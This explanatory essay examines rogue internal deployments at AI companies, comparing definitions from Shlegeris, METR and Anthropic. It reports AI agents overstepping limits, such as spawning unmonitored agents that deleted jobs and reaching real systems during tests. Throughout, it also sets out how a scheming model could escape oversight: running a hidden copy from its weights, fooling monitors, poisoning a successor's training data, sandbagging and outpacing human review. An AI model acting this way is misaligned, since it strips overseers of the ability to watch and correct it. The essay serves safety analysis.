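# Rogue internal deployments of AI, and how many chances a misaligned AI gets to take over

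## How AI companies use their own models, and why misalignment there matters

Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own models for its own work, often before anyone outside the company can use them. In 2026, developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rely on it for much of the programming and research behind their next models, and the models doing this work have access to the company's code, computers and training runs. In June 2024, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that a catastrophe might begin with copies of a model running on the company's own computers outside its safety measures. He called this a rogue internal deployment. Safety measures are the monitoring, access limits and security that a company applies to every authorised use of a model. A catastrophe is an unacceptable end result, such as an AI seizing power, rather than a step towards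 one.

### Models, weights and agents

A model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that make up the trained model. Training software, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. It runs the model on vast amounts of text and then on practice tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the numbers towards values that would have scored better. This produces a capable model but no explanation of how it works, so developers mostly have to learn how a model will behave by testing and observing it.

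After training, a model's weights are a set of files that a computer can copy like any others. Running a copy requires the weights, the software that performs the calculations, and enough specialised chips to hold the weights in memory. A leading model needs one or more data-centre servers, a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. With enough chips, thousands of copies can run at once from the same set of weights. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI ordinarily do not receive the weights of the strongest models. They send requests to copies running on computers the company controls, and the company can refuse those requests or cut customers off. Someone with the weights and enough computers could run the model without the company's permission.

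An agent is a model set up to carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. Software gives the model a task, the model writes a command, and the software runs the command and returns the result. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. Agents can also start other agents and give them parts of the task. A transcript is the record of the model's text, its commands and their results. Companies rely mainly on transcripts to find out what their agents did.

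How much an agent can do depends on its weights and on its permissions, such as which files it may edit, which machines it may start jobs on, and whether it can reach the internet. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, treats a model's weights and architecture as only part of an "AI system", which also includes its prompts and the databases it draws on. Two copies with identical weights can therefore pose quite different risks, depending on where they run and which permissions, prompts and databases they have.

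### Why companies use their strongest models internally first

Part of the reason is simply order of events. A model exists inside the company before the company can sell it, and staff can put it to work while testing continues. But Stix and colleagues also describe an economic motive. The scarcest and most valuable labour at an AI company is that of its AI researchers, and a model that can do some of their work helps to build a better model, which can do more of it. A company that is ahead can use its lead to get further ahead. It may then prefer to keep its best model to itself, and the primer forecast that a growing number of systems would spend their whole working lives inside the companies that made them. (The primer reserves "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use. The wider sense also covers a company's own use of a model already on sale, since its agents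 may have the same access either way.)

That forecast dates from April 2025, when very little was public about internal use. The companies have since become open about the aim. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where an AI designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic adds that it has not reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable. The September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

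Competition pushes companies the same way, because the steps people still do limit how fast research can go. If AI made four-fifths of the work instantaneous and people did the remaining fifth at the old speed, the whole process would run at most five times faster. Halving the human part would raise that limit to ten times. Each human step removed therefore speeds up the process more than the one before, and the remaining steps look more and more like delays. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a later Apollo Research report, applies this reasoning to AI development and cites Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions there spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

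### The scale of internal use in 2026

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Pistillo and colleagues quote. OpenAI publishes the ratio of its agents' running time to its staff's working time. By November, its research organisation was using 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday, according to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the Apollo report cites.

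According to OpenAI, total agent running time in its research organisation was below total human labour before June 2026, had reached 3.1 agent workdays per human workday by mid-August, and rose to 5.7 about three months later. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish. A ratio of 5.7 therefore doesn't mean that agents do the work of nearly six extra researchers for each one employed.

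Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told a conference in June 2026 that he had been managing perhaps a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days he managed thousands or tens of thousands, as Goldman (2026) reported for *Fortune*. He had not written a line of code by hand in eight months. Cherny is not a typical employee, but heavy use has spread well beyond enthusiasts. At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was only a modest user. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

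The agents mostly do technical work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and had grown further by August. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also increased notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because people now took their problems to agents. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve.

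The agents still fail often. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved inference, the software that runs trained models. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed a person to step in at least once. People at OpenAI and Anthropic still set research priorities and decide whether to release a model. Anthropic reports no measured part of its AI research in which Claude works fully autonomously.

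All of these numbers come from the companies, which choose what to count and when to publish it. Outsiders have had limited means of checking them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, received unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers cannot retrace the reasoning behind them.

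### How much of this work people read

With so many agents at work, other AI models do most of the monitoring. Anthropic's monitors scan transcripts and flag roughly 100,000 a week as potentially harmful. Automated filtering and AI-written summaries then narrow these down, and people read about 50, or one in every 2,000 flagged. Pistillo and colleagues compiled this account from Anthropic's *Measurements* page and its August 2026 risk report.

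The share of all activity is much smaller. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. Since they flag 100,000 a week, the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, and 50 of those is at most one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, the Apollo report infers from the company's disclosures that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding transcripts went to further review.

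Such fractions may be less worrying than they sound, because most of what coding agents do is routine and a good filter could in principle send the few alarming transcripts to human reviewers. But nobody has publicly shown how well the filter works from end to end. Apollo Research has tested both companies' automated monitors by planting bad behaviour in real transcripts, but neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summarising and human-review steps. The monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch, because they are similar models.

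Companies cannot have people read everything their AI agents write. When OpenAI used AI to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 coordinated agents ran for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading this output full-time would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years.

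### Misalignment and scheming

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. An agent that rewrites a test so that its broken code appears to pass is misaligned, because it is pursuing the appearance of success, which its developers did not want. An agent that deletes the wrong file because it misread an instruction has made a mistake, which does not by itself make it misaligned. Scheming is a kind of misalignment in which an AI deliberately hides its misaligned aims so that it can pursue them later. For example, a scheming agent might behave well while it believes people are watching so that it keeps its access for later. An agent that cheats openly is misaligned but is not scheming.

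Developers cannot yet rule out either. They have no training method that reliably gives a model the aims they intend, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded in September 2026 that no lab had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring. Developers also cannot rely on tests to reveal misalignment, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

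The argument is that developers cannot rule out scheming; how likely it is in any particular model remains an open question. Scheming would matter more inside an AI company than almost anywhere else because of what agents there can access. A misaligned agent working for an ordinary customer might damage that customer's files. One working on AI research could tamper with the data or scoring used to train the next model so that it inherited the agent's aims, and could also sabotage the tests meant to catch this. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a misalignment cycle, in which each generation is more capable than the last and helps build the next. The cycle is still hypothetical, although in 2026 internal agents at several companies did break through limits set for them. An agent inside the company may also be close to the model weights and the chips that run them, which is the situation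 that concerned Shlegeris.

One question is whether a catastrophe would begin with a rogue internal deployment, rather than with weights that had left the company or an AI doing harm through work it was authorised to do. Another is how many chances a misaligned AI would get to take over before people caught and withdrew it, or retrained it so that it no longer wanted to. It might get a single decisive opportunity, or it might first make many failed attempts from which people could learn.

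## What counts as a rogue deployment

A rogue deployment is a running copy of a model to which the developer's safety measures do not apply. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Buck Shlegeris, 2024) introduced the term and defined it as "a deployment of your model where the safety measures are absent". "Deployment" covers every use of the model, even one researcher's use of it inside the company. "Rogue" refers to the conditions in which the model is running, not its aims, so a stolen copy of a perfectly obedient model would be a rogue deployment if a thief ran it.

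### Shlegeris's definition

Shlegeris starts from a company whose model is so powerful that it would pose a substantial risk of catastrophe without safety measures. The company therefore depends on measures such as trusted monitoring, in which a weaker, trusted model reads everything the stronger model does. It also depends on security that makes the weights harder to copy out of the company.

A rogue deployment could begin with an AI hacking the data centre it runs in and then hiding extra copies of itself from its creators, but the simplest version needs no hacking. Suppose a company sends every transcript of its strongest model to a trusted monitor, then gives an agent based on that model some AI development work on a machine that holds the model's weights. The agent can write a program that loads those weights, runs them on chips it already has access to, and lets the resulting copy issue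 commands. The company's software still sends the monitor the original agent's transcripts, but nothing sends it the new copy's. The monitor could therefore have caught the agent only while it was writing the program.

The definition sets no minimum size. At the small end, Shlegeris imagines a model that has permission to use 100 GPU-hours for a training run (GPUs are the chips that run these models) and uses them to run an unauthorised agent instead. At the large end, a model has compromised a data centre so thoroughly that it can use most of its chips without people noticing. Both are rogue deployments, although the small one might end within an hour.

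### Terminal and instrumental catastrophes

Shlegeris uses the term "terminal catastrophe" for the unacceptable end result, such as an AI or a human adversary amassing power. An instrumental catastrophe is an earlier event that takes the situation out of people's control, making a terminal catastrophe likely and much harder to prevent. Establishing a rogue deployment is his central example.

He therefore distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe. In one, something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place, and this starts a rogue deployment that then causes the catastrophe. In the other, the safety measures cover every copy of the model throughout but don't reveal what is happening until too late. For instance, a model that writes analyses for an intelligence agency might insert carefully chosen errors that lead the agency to recommend a foolish war, and monitors could read every word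 without noticing the pattern.

The phrase "central example" allows for exceptions in both directions. An engineer who runs an unmonitored copy of a model for an afternoon has started a rogue deployment, but if the model has no misaligned aims, a terminal catastrophe is hardly more likely than before. An agent might also bring about an instrumental catastrophe without a rogue deployment, by corrupting its successor's training data while fully monitored but unnoticed. Counting rogue deployments would therefore be a poor way to measure how often a company had come close to disaster.

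Shlegeris used this division to recommend that companies write their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, in two parts. The first would show that while the safety measures are in place, the AI cannot directly cause a catastrophe. The second would show that no rogue deployment can start under the same conditions. People tend to leave the second part to a company's security staff, but Shlegeris thought this was a mistake and wanted the people responsible for AI safety to take responsibility for both. If the agents that write a company's software are scheming, their best strategy quite likely involves a rogue deployment, because their work gives them the access they would need.

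### Where it runs and who starts it

A rogue external deployment begins when the model's weights leave the company. Whoever holds them can run the model on other hardware and retrain it to remove its safety training. In a rogue internal deployment, the copy runs in the developer's own data centre. A company may be able to detect departing weights by limiting how much data can leave the data centre. That limit doesn't help against a copy that stays inside, but the company knows the copy must be there and can shut down the whole building as a last resort.

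Shlegeris deliberately left open who the adversary is. A scheming AI might start a rogue internal deployment, as described above. An employee might start one for personal gain or out of fanaticism. For example, they might use privileged access to set up a private agent, remove its safety training and train it on dangerous data that the company had withheld. Senior leaders might run the model outside the rules in a power struggle with colleagues, critics, competitors, regulators or governments.

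Outside hackers could also run a rogue deployment, though stealing the weights is the more obvious threat. If they broke in but could not get the weights out, they could run the model where it was and use it remotely. Shlegeris compares this to an attacker who breaks into a computer that holds a secret signing key and uses the computer to sign messages without taking the key. These adversaries may also work together, and he thought that spies inside a company would very likely collaborate with attackers outside it.

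Most of the people on this list are malicious or careless. Joe Collman, a researcher on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, commented that the list was too narrow. He thought one central case was an employee who believes that running the model without authorisation would be good for the world and can make a compelling case for it. Shlegeris agreed. Such a person may be harder to guard against than a thief, because colleagues who hear the argument may help.

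Shlegeris suggested that defences against rogue insiders and outside attackers might mostly be enough against scheming AIs of roughly human ability, because all three would exploit many of the same weaknesses. He offered this as a quick opinion, not a worked-out argument. The suggestion is limited by scale, since a company might have a handful of spies on its staff, whereas one scheming model could be behind tens of thousands of agents at once, all with legitimate access.

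### Later definitions from METR and Anthropic

In a later comment on his post, Shlegeris wrote that its point still seemed very important to him and that he still thought it had been underrated when he wrote it. He added that anyone trying to reduce the risk from internal use of possibly misaligned agents should probably think more about rogue internal deployments than about models copying themselves out of the company. By 2026, formal risk assessments were using the term, but its meaning had changed.

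METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR wanted to know whether the agents working inside AI companies could start such a deployment themselves (it concluded that they plausibly could, on a minimal scale), so its definition depends on whether people are still in charge rather than on safety measures. Shlegeris instead asks whether the safety measures still apply, whoever removed them. One of his standard examples, a gang running stolen weights, would not count under METR's definition, because the gang knows about its agents and wants them to run.

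The "or" in METR's phrase "without human knowledge or permission" is ambiguous. The phrase probably includes agents that people know about but have not allowed, because METR also assessed whether a rogue deployment could withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down, and a company can only try to shut down something it knows about. Under a stricter reading, people must neither know about the agents nor have allowed them, so a group of unapproved agents would stop being a rogue deployment as soon as an engineer noticed it, even if nobody could stop it. Permission is therefore the more important half of the definition. METR's wording does not specify whose permission is enough, and some of the hard cases depend on that.

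Anthropic uses a third definition in its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. A "persistent rogue internal deployment" is an instance that the model launches with reduced safeguards so that the instance can run unmonitored on Anthropic's systems for a sustained period. The instance might have its own chips, or it might be a program with specially privileged access to the service through which Anthropic runs its models, in which case it would not need access to the weights. Anthropic treats a model copying itself to outside servers as a separate danger.

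Anthropic's definition includes only deployments that the model itself starts and that last at least a few days. The company assesses shorter rogue deployments under a different heading, the targeted undermining of safety research. This separation fits badly with Shlegeris's view of how catastrophes might begin. He thought many plausible ones would start with a tiny rogue deployment, perhaps ten GPUs for one hour, in which the AI could still take thousands of unrestricted actions in search of a way to establish a longer-lasting deployment. A company that analyses short and long deployments separately could miss how one leads to the other.

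According to Anthropic's report, a model could also start a rogue deployment without scheming. The company found no misaligned goals in Mythos Preview that would motivate this kind of power-seeking, but considered it at least somewhat plausible that the model would launch a rogue internal deployment to finish a task, for example to get around a missing permission or a limit on how fast it could send requests.

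### Cases on which the definitions disagree

An engineer in a hurry might run the model directly from its weights because the monitored service is slow. Shlegeris mentions this kind of case, in which an employee skips or overrides safety steps out of laziness or incompetence. Under his definition, the copy is a rogue deployment because it is running without its monitor, even if the engineer meant no harm. Under METR's definition it is not, at least if the engineer's own permission is enough, because a person knows about the agent and chose to run it.

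*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report of that month, describes a similar episode at Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI or covering it with automated transcript monitoring. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring did not cover those either. People found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this without a monitoring record.

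The episode comes close to Shlegeris's definition of a rogue internal deployment because two important safety measures were missing. It fits METR's definition poorly because a person had set the task, which involved starting new agents, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Yet nobody knew what those agents were doing or could reconstruct it afterwards. An organisation that looked only for agents acting without permission could overlook an episode like this, even though it would have given a scheming model an excellent opportunity.

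Whether an authorised agent creates a rogue deployment by diverting its computing allowance depends on what it runs. If the agent uses the allowance for an unrelated calculation, it has misused company property, but no extra copy of the model is running and there is no rogue deployment under any of the definitions. If it runs an unmonitored copy of itself that nobody approved, as in Shlegeris's example of the 100 GPU-hours, the result is a rogue deployment under both his definition and METR's, even though people approved the computing time.

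Suppose the agent starts twenty more agents through the company's normal, monitored service, for a purpose that nobody gave it. Every safety measure applies to the new agents, so they are not a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense, but they are one under METR's definition because no person knows about them or has allowed them. This is the reverse of the result for the engineer in a hurry. The difference matters in practice because people read so few transcripts that agents like these could finish their work before anyone learned that they existed, even with software monitoring them.

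Shlegeris classes a catastrophe as one *without* a rogue deployment if the monitor was fooled but still running. His example is a long-lasting jailbreak, an input that makes the trusted monitor report every time that nothing is wrong. METR's definition of a rogue deployment also excludes an agent that people have authorised to run, even when they don't understand its conduct and would object if they did.

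Finally, a company's leaders might secretly run a copy without the usual monitoring. Shlegeris explicitly counts this as a rogue deployment. METR's definition excludes it, since several people know about the copy and have approved it, and those people may be the ones who grant permission for everything else. This is the most serious gap in a definition based on human permission, because the copy may be doing exactly what the leaders want while everyone who might object is unaware of it. Shlegeris's definition also has a weakness here, as it presupposes safety measures that bind the leaders. If they can formally exempt a project from monitoring whenever they like, it is unclear whether the measures are absent or were never meant to apply.

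| Case | Shlegeris: safety measures absent | METR: no human knowledge or permission |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs a hidden, unmonitored copy of itself on its computing allowance | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer skips monitoring out of laziness | Yes | No, if the engineer's permission is enough |
| Agent starts unrequested agents through the monitored service | No | Yes |
| Authorised agent fools a monitor that is still running | No | No |
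| Leaders secretly run an unmonitored copy | Yes | No |
| Thieves run stolen weights | Yes (external) | No |

### Collman's objection

Collman challenged the answer for the fooled monitor. He saw no clear general line between a safety measure that failed because its designers specified or built it badly, which would not make a deployment rogue, and one that an adversary subverted, which would. A long-lasting jailbreak does subvert the monitor, so in that sense the safety measure is absent, although the software is still running. Collman separated three conditions that the word "absent" does not distinguish: the measure appears to be in effect, it is running as its designers intended, and it is providing the safety that the company wanted from it. The fooled monitor meets the first condition and fails the third, and whether it meets the second is debatable.

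Shlegeris replied that he would not call it a rogue deployment if a single measure failed unnoticed while all the others were working. He meant that the model had ended up running in a fundamentally different system architecture from the one the company designed. This is a better test than whether safety measures are "absent". It explains why a hidden copy counts and a model that fools its monitor does not, since the fooled monitor is still where its designers put it, while the hidden copy never had one. The test also covers rogue internal deployments that remain subject to some safety measures, as most do. For example, a hidden copy in the company's data centre is still subject to the limit on data leaving the building.

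Some cases are hard to classify with this test. If an agent changes one line in a settings file so that its transcripts no longer reach the monitor, that could count as a single failed measure in an otherwise intact system or as a new system with no monitor. The Anthropic episode is similarly hard to classify, because the agents ran with their permission checks switched off in a setup that the employee had apparently been using all along. But the distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. To stop copies that bypass the monitor, a company has to control who can reach the weights and chips and check what is running on the chips. Those steps don't help if an agent has learned to deceive the monitor, in which case the company has to improve the monitor itself.

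Collman found the reply clarifying but kept the more important half of his objection. He still argued that an AI becomes much freer to take the many suspicious actions a catastrophe would probably require, whether it evades a safety measure by running elsewhere or subverts the measure where it runs. He accepted that a compromised measure would more likely lead first to a rogue deployment than directly to a catastrophe. But he doubted that a company that had reliably prevented rogue deployments would then have a good chance of catching an AI that misbehaved under monitoring.

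Collman's doubt concerns how detection failures combine. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of detecting any one suspicious action, and a catastrophe requires a thousand of them. If each action carries an independent risk of detection, the AI would complete all thousand undetected only about once in 23,000 tries. If a single trick with the same 1% risk of detection hides all thousand actions, the AI would succeed 99 times in 100. A rogue deployment is one way to make the failures coincide, and he said he would be surprised if it were the only one.

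## Why a catastrophe might begin with a rogue deployment

Collman's objection takes for granted that a catastrophe would require a great many suspicious actions. Shlegeris's case for worrying about rogue deployments rests on the same assumption. In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* he argues that causing a catastrophe is fundamentally hard for an AI, whereas starting a rogue deployment is fundamentally easy. The argument has four premises:

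1. An AI that is not far beyond human ability has to take very many actions to cause a catastrophe.
2. While the safety measures apply, each of those actions gives the company a chance to notice.
3. Starting a rogue deployment takes only a few actions.
4. Once a rogue deployment is running, the AI is far less constrained and can take the many actions it still needs.

If all four are true, a scheming AI would do better to take a few risky actions to escape the safety measures than to work towards a catastrophe while under them. Its best route to a catastrophe would then probably include a rogue deployment.

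The first premise rests on how hard it is to seize power. An AI would have to build up enormous wealth, develop weapons or win influence over huge numbers of people, all of which people usually find very difficult. Shlegeris thinks it could do this through either a few wildly superhuman actions or many more ordinary ones. He did not expect the first AIs capable of transforming the world to be wildly cleverer than people, so they would have to take many ordinary actions. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem fits this so far. Its agents achieved something no person had managed, but they needed 130 billion tokens. The argument would not apply to a future AI that could outwit governments in a handful of moves.

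Starting a rogue deployment requires nothing as difficult. Shlegeris estimated that a model that can already read its own weights and use suitable chips would need about twenty lines of simple code to start one.

### How much the number of actions matters

Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor has a 0.1% chance of noticing each suspicious action, independently of the others. The chance that it misses them all is 0.999 raised to the number of actions, which is 98% for 20 actions and about 0.005%, or one in 22,000, for 10,000 actions.

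A weak monitor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing each action is almost useless against a plan of 20 actions but almost certain to catch a plan of 10,000. The expected number of detections is the number of actions multiplied by the chance of noticing each one, which is 0.02 for the short plan and ten for the long one. To hide the long plan as well as the short one, the AI would have to reduce the monitor's chance of noticing each action to two in a million.

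As Collman's objection implies, the result changes a great deal if the chances of catching each action aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor would miss every action in the plan, perhaps because it is a similar model with similar weaknesses, and that otherwise the earlier figures apply. Then 10,000 actions go unnoticed about 10% of the time, more than 2,000 times as often as before. The chance that 20 actions go unnoticed barely changes. The short plan is now only about ten times as likely as the long one to escape notice, down from about 20,000 times.

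On these numbers, a scheming AI would still prefer the rogue deployment. But a company that had prevented every rogue deployment would have much less reason to feel safe. Making the monitor more sensitive would not help, because raising its chance of detecting each action from 0.1% to 1% would leave the 10% unchanged. The company would need a second check that fails for different reasons. Nobody knows how large the shared blind spot is, so it is unclear which of the two calculations is closer to the truth.

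Shared failures do happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests, built by an outside partner, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and in four cases it gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of these cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only in August. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed none of this until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

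The models were not hiding anything, so the episode is no evidence that a scheming AI could create such a blind spot for itself. But it does show that 141,000 transcripts should not be counted as 141,000 independent chances to notice a problem, because one mistake in the setup can affect thousands of runs. Anthropic had kept its transcripts, so it could later search about 481 million of them. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious as the four. A copy running outside the company's systems might leave no transcripts to search, which is one reason a rogue deployment is worse than a monitor's mistake.

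### Corrupting a successor

Shlegeris himself raised the clearest exception to the first premise. He allowed that an AI might find actions with so much leverage that it would need only a few of them, although he knew of no compelling reason to expect AIs to be especially good at finding them. The best case he had heard was that an AI might sabotage the alignment of its successors, for example by poisoning their training data, so that a later and more capable model with the aims it had planted would do the hard work of taking over.

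This is the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe. Besides tampering with its successor's training and tests, a misaligned agent could slow down or subvert the research meant to reduce misalignment. A company that failed to recognise the problem might then deploy the successor with too few safeguards. Agents at the leading companies already have much of the access they would need to do this. They help generate and filter training data, supply some of the scores, and summarise test results.

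None of these steps has to involve a rogue deployment. While doing its authorised work, an agent could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on) in the successor, and every copy of the successor could then run in the company's normal, monitored systems. One reader who replied to Shlegeris's post used this possibility to argue that ruling out rogue deployments would not be enough. Outsiders rarely manage to cause catastrophes, so the argument from many actions works well for harms that an outsider could also attempt, but much less well for an insider whose job is to build the next AI.

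The number of actions the sabotage would take depends on the method. Subverting a research programme over several months would take many actions and give monitors many chances to notice. Altering a dataset the agent is already responsible for might take only a few, but the alteration would have to survive any later filtering, training and testing. Anthropic considers it difficult to insert a capable backdoor into its current training process without detection, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report. The commentary finds this part of Anthropic's case unsatisfying, partly because it also relies on the judgement that few actors would want to try.

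The aims would also have to survive from one generation of models to the next. If each model had, for illustration, an 80% chance of passing them on intact, they would survive five handovers only about a third of the time. The odds could improve as the cycle went on, since each successor would be more capable than the last. A single handover might be enough if the next model were already capable of taking over.

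Even then, the successor would have to take the many actions that a catastrophe requires, a problem its predecessor had avoided. If the company monitored it as closely as a model that might be scheming, those actions would expose it unless the monitor had a blind spot. The danger is greatest if the old model rigged the new model's alignment tests and the company relaxes its safety measures because of the good results. The successor would then have much of the freedom of a rogue deployment, with the company's full permission. A company that relies on its models' good motives is therefore more exposed to this kind of sabotage than one that keeps its safety measures in place regardless of test results.

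### Harm that looks like ordinary work

Other routes to catastrophe might involve thousands of actions with almost nothing for a monitor to detect. Besides the slanted intelligence analyses described earlier, Shlegeris imagined a popular AI companion slowly shifting public opinion through a bias in each answer too slight to spot. He also imagined models planning extensively in text whose hidden meaning neither people nor monitors could recognise, and models sabotaging safety research so that a company trusted a system it should not.

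These cases cast doubt on the second premise, that each action gives the company a chance to notice. If a single answer contains no visible sign of the plan, the chance of noticing it is close to zero, and the total chance may still be small after 10,000 answers. Because the evidence exists only in the pattern across answers, a company would have to compare large numbers of them with what an honest model would have written, rather than check transcripts one at a time for dangerous commands.

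Deliberately poor work, which researchers call sandbagging, is the version closest to what agents do inside AI companies. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic considers sandbagging spread thinly across safety research inherently hard to detect, but argues that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company might well catch it. Mowshowitz agrees that a model that consciously sandbags would probably give itself away over time. He is less sure about a model that lacks the motivation to do the work well. He thinks this lack of motivation already affects models' work to some extent, but doubts that the effects are large enough yet to be a serious problem.

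Monitors that look for signs of bad intentions in a model's written reasoning may also miss some misalignment, because a model may not need to write down a misaligned aim to act on it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR argued that Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never became obvious in the company's tests. METR considered this unlikely in practice and judged the risk from that model to be low, in part because its abilities were limited.

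For a scheming AI, subtle harm is unreliable because it works only through other people's decisions. An analyst may ignore a slanted report, and a second laboratory may repeat a sabotaged experiment and get the correct result. An AI that wanted a dependable route to power might therefore prefer a rogue deployment. But a company cannot treat the absence of rogue deployments as evidence that its agents are working honestly.

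### Opportunities a company cannot use

Having many opportunities to notice failed attempts helps a company only if it can see how its model is being used. Shlegeris gave the example of a company that sells access to a dangerous model with strict privacy guarantees. People trying to misuse the model could gradually refine a jailbreak, and the company could not study their failures and respond. He thought preventing this might mean forbidding AI companies to promise such strict privacy, or making them check their customers' identities thoroughly.

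Privacy matters most for outside customers, because a company doesn't have to promise its own agents any. But gaps in internal monitoring can have the same effect. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI reports monitoring its strongest models in "most" of the settings where they run, and they quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". If an agent can do all the harmful work in a setting that nobody monitors, extra steps don't make it more likely to be caught, because the same gap hides them all.

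### How easy it is to start a rogue deployment

Twenty lines of code are enough only if the agent already has the access that the code would use. Shlegeris said that whether rogue internal deployments are a problem depends on what access AIs need to do their work. An agent that can only send requests to a monitored service and receive text in return has no weights to load. If agents do a lot of research with direct access to the weights, he thought, the problem is probably a large one.

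He was particularly doubtful about a company that gave its agents full access to the weights and plenty of chips, and relied on a simple scheme such as trusted monitoring. He thought that company would find it very hard to rule out rogue internal deployments with confidence. He did not know how expensive it would be to monitor internal use carefully enough to prevent them.

The small number of steps also helps the company, because it can work out in advance which steps matter and watch those far more closely than the rest. If it raised the chance of noticing each of the 20 actions in the earlier illustration from 0.1% to 10%, the whole series would go unnoticed only 12% of the time. At 20% per action, that falls to about 1%. Scrutiny this close would be too expensive or produce far too many false alarms if the company applied it to everything its agents do, but it might be practical for the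 use of weights and chips alone. The third premise is true of a company with generous permissions and uniform monitoring, but a company could make it false by guarding a few critical steps well.

The fourth premise also needs a qualification, since a rogue deployment is less constrained but rarely free of every limit. Staff may ask why some chips are busy, and other security systems still monitor the network. A rogue deployment can still be by far the better route for the AI, even with some risk of being noticed. Suppose these remaining defences had a 0.01% chance of noticing each action, a tenth of the monitor's chance. An AI that needed 20 actions to start the deployment and 10,000 afterwards would complete them all unnoticed about 36% of the time. With the monitor in place throughout, and no shared blind spot, it would manage this about once in 22,000 tries.

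### From a small deployment to a larger one

The tiny rogue deployment that Shlegeris imagined, with ten GPUs for an hour, could not take over anything, but the AI could use it to look for a way to get a larger one. Most of its attempts will probably fail. Under monitoring, each failure is a suspicious action that could end the effort, but in the small rogue deployment failures may only use up time, and the AI needs just one success within the hour. It would then have more time and more chips to look for a better deployment.

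Shlegeris expected thousands of actions in that hour, or about one every second or two. That is fast for a large model that has to think about each result, so a few hundred may be more realistic for a single copy, though several copies working at once could make up some of the difference. Either way, the search is short compared with the time people take to respond.

Pistillo and colleagues give an example from OpenAI in which the monitoring worked. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Anthropic's human reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. These delays may be acceptable for discovering that a model tends to misbehave, but they are far too long to interrupt a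 search that takes an hour.

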